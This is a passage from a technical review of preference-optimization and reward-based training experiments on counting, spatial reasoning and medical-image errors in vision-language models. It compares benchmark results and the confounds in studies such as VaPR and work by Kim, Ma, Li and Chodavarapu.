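On average, counting and spatial relations each improved by 0.9 points. Ten of the twelve changes are gains, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time if the changes were independent. They aren't fully independent, because all six models were trained on the same pairs and answered the same questions. But the overall score also rose with the amount of data. The smallest model scored 67.5% after training on 3,000 pairs, 68.3% after 10,000 and 69.0% after 30,000, and the other five models also improved with each of these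 increases. The effect is therefore probably real, but small.

VaPR's headline figures are much larger. The 7B LLaVA improved by a relative average of 7% across ten benchmarks, but about three quarters of that gain comes from LLaVA-Bench, NaturalBench and a test of reading text in images. NaturalBench pairs similar images with different correct answers. GPT-4 graded LLaVA-Bench and the text-reading test.

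A comparison by Wadhawan and colleagues gives more direct evidence on whether judges cause these errors. Following the SIMA method, they had each student write two answers to each of 10,000 of their prompts and choose between them. They trained one copy of each student on these self-judged pairs, another on the edited pairs for the same prompts, and a third on 17,000 pairs from POVID, in which GPT-4V had written the wrong answers. The scores are for all CV-Bench questions.

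| Student | Before training | Self-judged pairs | POVID pairs | Edited pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 62.1% | 60.9% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| LLaVA 1.5, 13B | 62.5% | 61.0% | 63.9% | 64.2% |
| Qwen2-VL, 2B | 66.5% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2-VL, 7B | 75.7% | 75.4% | 75.8% | 76.0% |

With the prompts held fixed, the edited pairs did better than the self-judged pairs by 0.6 to 3.2 points. The edited pairs raised the scores of all four students, while the self-judged pairs lowered the scores of three. The judge's mistakes could explain this, but so could other differences between the two sets. About 20% of the self-judged pairs consisted of two identical answers, which a student can learn nothing from, and the chosen answers in the self-judged pairs came from the student instead of a reference.

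POVID's pairs had a different weakness, which was that their rejected answers did not match the preferred ones in style and length. The 7B LLaVA soon ranked nearly all the pairs correctly during training, probably because it could rely on these differences and make little use of the image. It learned to rank VaPR's pairs more slowly and never reached 100% accuracy on them.

### Inserted errors and the student's own errors

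An editor that cannot see the image has no information about which mistakes the student makes. Five published counting examples give an exact number in both answers, and the two numbers differ by one in only one of them. Wadhawan and colleagues, for instance, change three motorcycles to six and three bears to seven. If models usually miscount by one, these pairs mostly correct errors the students rarely make.

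Such pairs can still help. Suppose a student looks at the photograph of three apples and gives "three" a probability of 40%, "four" 50% and "five" 10%. Its typical error is "four", but the edited pair contrasts "three" with "five". The probabilities come from a score $z$ for each possible word, and the effect of the pair on these scores follows from

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_k}\left[\ln\pi(\text{three})-\ln\pi(\text{five})\right] = \begin{cases}+1 & k=\text{three}\\ -1 & k=\text{five}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

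A training step that raises the score of "three" by 0.5 lowers that of "five" by 0.5 and leaves "four" unchanged. The probabilities are then 54% for "three", 41% for "four" and 5% for "five", so the student now answers correctly. If the pair had contrasted "three" with "four", the same step would have given 62%, 29% and 9%. The mismatched pair raises the log-odds of "three" over "four" half as much as the matched pair does.

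This calculation assumes that each score can change independently. In a real model the scores depend on shared parameters, so training on "five" may or may not affect the score for "four". The student can also learn a shortcut. Four of the five published examples replace the true number with a larger one. If the whole dataset follows this pattern, a student could rank many pairs correctly by preferring the smaller number, whatever the image shows.

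### Medical images

In medicine, a position error can mean that a model places a finding in the wrong lung. *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared nine variants of DPO on two 7-billion-parameter medical models, LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision. Each variant used preference pairs based on 10,000 instructions.

| Variant | Preferred | Rejected |
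|---|---|---|
| Text-Hallu (two versions) | Reference answer | The same answer with errors inserted by GPT-4o |
| Text-Noise (two versions) | Reference answer | The student's answer to a noisy copy of the image |
| IRPO | Of 20 student answers, the closest in wording to the reference | The least close |
| Image-Noise, Image-ROI | Reference answer with the real image | The same answer with noise over the whole image or its key region |
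| mDPO | Reference answer with the real image | The student's answer to a cropped image, and the cropped image itself |
| MMedPO | Reference answer with the real image | A wrong answer by GPT-4o, and an image with noise over the key region |

None of these variants uses an AI judge to choose between two answers. GPT-4o wrote the rejected answers in three of them, and the student wrote them in four. The benchmark therefore shows how much the models still get wrong when the labels don't depend on an AI judge, but it doesn't test AI judges directly.

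All nine DPO variants made both models more accurate at answering questions about medical images, but so did supervised training on the reference answers. LLaVA-Med's accuracy rose from 38.7% to 41.0% with supervised training and to between 39.0% and 42.0% with DPO. HuatuoGPT-Vision's rose from 49.1% to 51.9% with supervised training and to between 49.6% and 53.2% with DPO. Only three variants beat supervised training on LLaVA-Med, and only four did on HuatuoGPT-Vision.

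The ranking also changed between the two models. IRPO tied for last on LLaVA-Med and came second on HuatuoGPT-Vision, while mDPO came second on LLaVA-Med and second to last on HuatuoGPT-Vision. Kim and colleagues suspect that much of the benefit comes from the extra training itself. This is plausible because in eight of the nine variants the preferred answer is the reference answer, which supervised training also uses. Noise and cropping also produce arbitrary errors and rarely isolate the detail a model tends to get wrong.

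A physician and a medical student then examined LLaVA-Med's descriptions of 40 varied medical images and 40 chest X-rays. They rated how badly each answer misread the image and sorted the errors into four types: the wrong kind of scan, the wrong side or location, the wrong body part, and a location that is too vague. Side and location errors share one type, so the results don't show which improved. No type covers the wrong number of findings. The table gives the number of answers or errors.

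| LLaVA-Med version | Varied images, severe / minor misreadings | X-rays, severe / minor misreadings | Wrong side or location | Location too vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33 / 3 | 33 / 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Supervised training | 34 / 6 | 31 / 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Text-Hallu | 20 / 12 | 23 / 14 | 5 | 23 |
| MMedPO | 27 / 7 | 24 / 14 | 5 | 16 |

Text-Hallu turned many severe misreadings into minor ones but removed few. LLaVA-Med misread 36 of the 40 varied images before training and 32 afterwards, so it must have misread at least 28 of them both times. It also misread at least 36 of the 40 X-rays both times.

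Errors of side or location fell from 8 to between 3 and 5 after every kind of training, while vague locations became more common. An answer of "right lung" where the reference has "right lower lobe" is less likely to contain a wrong location because it is less specific. With so few errors, the fall could be due to chance, but it could also be due to vaguer answers rather than better reading of the images.

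### Pairs aimed at medical misreadings

Kim and colleagues then built 10,000 new pairs around the same four types of error. They used a keyword search to find words such as "left" or "lower lobe" in the reference answers, and GPT-4o replaced these with wrong but plausible ones, keeping the rest of each answer. For each image, they also retrieved a similar one that differed in the same respect, such as a scan with the problem on the other side.

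LLaVA-Med's overall accuracy rose to 45.6%, which is 3.6 points above the best of the nine earlier variants and 4.6 above supervised training. On 522 questions that mention a side or location, it got 26.6% right before training, 30.2% after supervised training, 32.9% with the best earlier variant and 36.0% with the new pairs. Each of these figures has a standard error of about two points, so the gain over accuracy before training is clear but the lead over the best earlier variant is not.

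Three versions of the training varied the text, the image or both, and reached overall accuracies of 45.5%, 45.6% and 45.4%. The image-only version contains no wrong answers. It trains the student to assign a higher probability to a correct answer when given the right image than when given the retrieved one. Since this version worked about as well as the others, what the pairs are about may matter more than how they present the error.

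Kim and colleagues used the same keyword method to choose the training examples and the test questions for each error type. Their supervised model learned from the original 10,000 instructions, which they had not selected for these errors, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing those examples from the effect of the preference labels. A supervised model trained on the new selection might have closed part of the gap.

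### Larger gains on positions

Some experiments with positions report much larger gains. In *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) rendered scenes with two objects, so they knew the positions exactly. A model could answer correctly when the options were "left" and "right", then switch to "behind" when that option was added. In a set of 55 extreme cases, a probe still recovered the correct relation from the model's activations 99.8% of the time. With a blank image, the probe did worse than chance.

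They then froze each model's image encoder and trained only the language part with DPO, on synthetic scenes of a single pair of objects. A question counted as solved only if the model answered correctly under all 24 orders of the four options. By this measure, accuracy rose by up to 100 points on their own scenes and by up to 68.0, 32.6 and 20.1 points on three public tests.

These are the largest gains among nine models, and the strict scoring magnifies them. LLaVA 1.5 7B solved only 0.9% of the four-option questions before training. A model that strongly favours the word "behind" fails three quarters of such questions however well its encoder represents the image, so removing the bias can produce a large gain. The gains still show that correct labels can repair some spatial errors without changing the encoder. Supervised training worked about as well as DPO, so pairing correct answers with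 wrong ones was not essential.

In *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs* (2025), a 4-billion-parameter model answered 47.7% of direction questions correctly after supervised training and 91.6% after DPO. Its average score, which includes estimates of distance and size, rose from 30.7% to 56.6%.

*Reducing Hallucination in Vision-Language Models via Stage-wise Preference Optimization under Distribution Shift* (Xu, 2026) provides much thinner evidence. Xu first gave a model with a 70-billion-parameter language component supervised training on basic recognition, then used DPO on harder questions about orientation, relations between objects and things that aren't in the image. The rejected answers contain small, plausible errors. On 839 test cases, three AI judges preferred the trained model's answer in 33% to 38% of comparisons and the base model's in 25%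 to 32%. Most of the rest were ties.

Xu reports no separate score for spatial questions. The evidence on them consists of example images, some AI-generated, which Xu describes as illustrative. The win rates may partly reflect the judges' bias toward detail, because Xu gave longer answers more weight in training.

### Rewards checked against annotated counts

Training can also do without pairs and compare each answer with a known count. Li, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Counting Symbols on Technical Drawings*, did this for floor plans, circuit diagrams, mechanical drawings and molecules. Their student, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, gave eight answers to each of 7,000 questions. Training made answers with an above-average reward more likely. If $N$ is the student's count and $N^*$ the true one, the count reward is

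$$R_{\text{count}} = \begin{cases}1 & N = N^*\\ \frac{1}{2}\max\left(0,\,1-\frac{|N-N^*|}{\max(N^*,1)}\right) & N \neq N^*\end{cases}$$

If there are three apples, the answer "three" gets a reward of 1, "four" gets 0.33 and "six" gets 0. A model can still reach the correct number by making two errors, such as missing one door and counting a window as a door. Where the drawings came with annotated boxes, the student therefore also had to draw a box around each object, and half of this reward depended on how well its boxes matched the annotated ones.

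The student's accuracy on 1,574 test questions rose from 49.3% to 54.3%, while supervised training on the same data lowered it to 46.4%. Its boxes also became much more accurate. When the correct count was between six and ten, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 49.4%.

Most of this gain depended on a third reward in addition to the annotations. This reward compared the student's answer with the sum of the student's own counts from enlarged views of the drawing's four quarters. Without it, accuracy reached only 50.3%. The reward includes a bonus when the sum is correct, but all eight answers share the same sum, so the bonus usually cancels when training compares them, leaving a reward for agreeing with the sum. Here a model's feedback on itself helped with counting, probably because the model saw the objects at a larger scale than when it answered.

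The gain also came mostly from one collection of computer-generated floor plans and circuits, where accuracy rose from 32.8% to 47.2%. Accuracy on the other four sources changed by between −2.7 and +3 points. The published percentages imply that about 75 of the 79 additional correct answers came from this collection. Because 2,155 of the training questions came from the same collection, the student may have learned to recognise its particular symbols.

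Li and colleagues trained the student only on technical drawings, but some of what it learned carried over to photographs. Its average error on photographs fell from 27.1 to 19.5 objects on one test and from 19.5 to 12.0 on another, though it still gave the exact number for only 16.8% and 5.6% of the images.

Removing the box reward lowered accuracy on the drawings by 1.9 points. *High-Resolution Visual Reasoning via Multi-Turn Grounding-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a similar reward for marking the right points in photographs had no significant benefit over rewarding the correct number alone. *Perception-R1* (2025) rewarded counting by the distance between predicted and annotated points. The *MiMo-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model trained both on rewards for correct counts and on human preferences.

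### Better labels or more practice

Almost all of these experiments combined two changes, giving the student correct labels and more practice on counts and positions. Supervised training on the same material can control for the practice, but its results varied. It lowered scores in VaPR and on the technical drawings, and did about as well as preference training in Ma and colleagues' experiment and on many of the medical tests.

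A poor choice of settings can make supervised training look worse than it is. In Kim and colleagues' trials on one medical dataset, the model's accuracy after three passes of supervised training over the data ranged from 37% to 45%, depending on the learning rate. In VaPR, supervised training also lowered the 7B Qwen2.5-VL's LLaVA-Bench score from 101.4 to 80.2, which suggests general damage to the model rather than a specific failure to learn counting.

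*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) varied the subject of the training questions. The training set had about 2,000 questions on positions, colours, counts and parts of objects, each with a correct answer and two wrong ones from the image annotations. For counts, the wrong answers were off by one and by two. The study used a different loss function from DPO, but it also trained the models to rank the correct answer above the wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on CV-Bench's spatial questions.

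| Model | Before training | All question types | Only spatial questions | No spatial questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5, 7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT, 7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2, 8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Most of the gain required training on spatial questions. This supports Xiao and colleagues' suspicion that HSA-DPO helped so little with relations because its pairs contained few relation errors. For LLaVA-NeXT, about two thirds of the gain also appeared for relation words that had occurred only in wrong answers during training, so the model had learned more than which words tend to be correct.

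Counting, by contrast, didn't improve detectably when the training covered all four types of question, even though that mix included counts with near misses. When the models trained on spatial questions alone, counting improved by about four points in LLaVA-NeXT and Idefics2 but not at all in LLaVA 1.5. Correct labels on counts were evidently not enough to improve counting here, although the small training set may be part of the reason.

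Some of the spatial gain also depended on the form of the question. The models improved by at most about three points when they had to judge whether a statement about a position was true. LLaVA 1.5 became more inclined to answer "yes" on POPE, whereas VaPR training made models answer "no" more often on NaturalBench. Chodavarapu repeated the benchmark with a plain grey image and found that, after training, seeing the picture no longer helped LLaVA 1.5 on spatial questions. An improvement on such questions can therefore come from better guessing.

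Practice in counting can also produce gains as large as those in VaPR. *Counting Circuits* (2026) trained models on synthetic counting images and tested them on real photographs. Accuracy rose from 42.2% to 47.9% for LLaVA 1.5 7B and from 88.0% to 90.2% for Qwen3-VL-8B. LLaVA's gain of 5.7 points is about twice the 2.9 points the same model gained on CV-Bench's counting questions after VaPR training. The tests differ, but practice alone could plausibly account for VaPR's improvement in counting.
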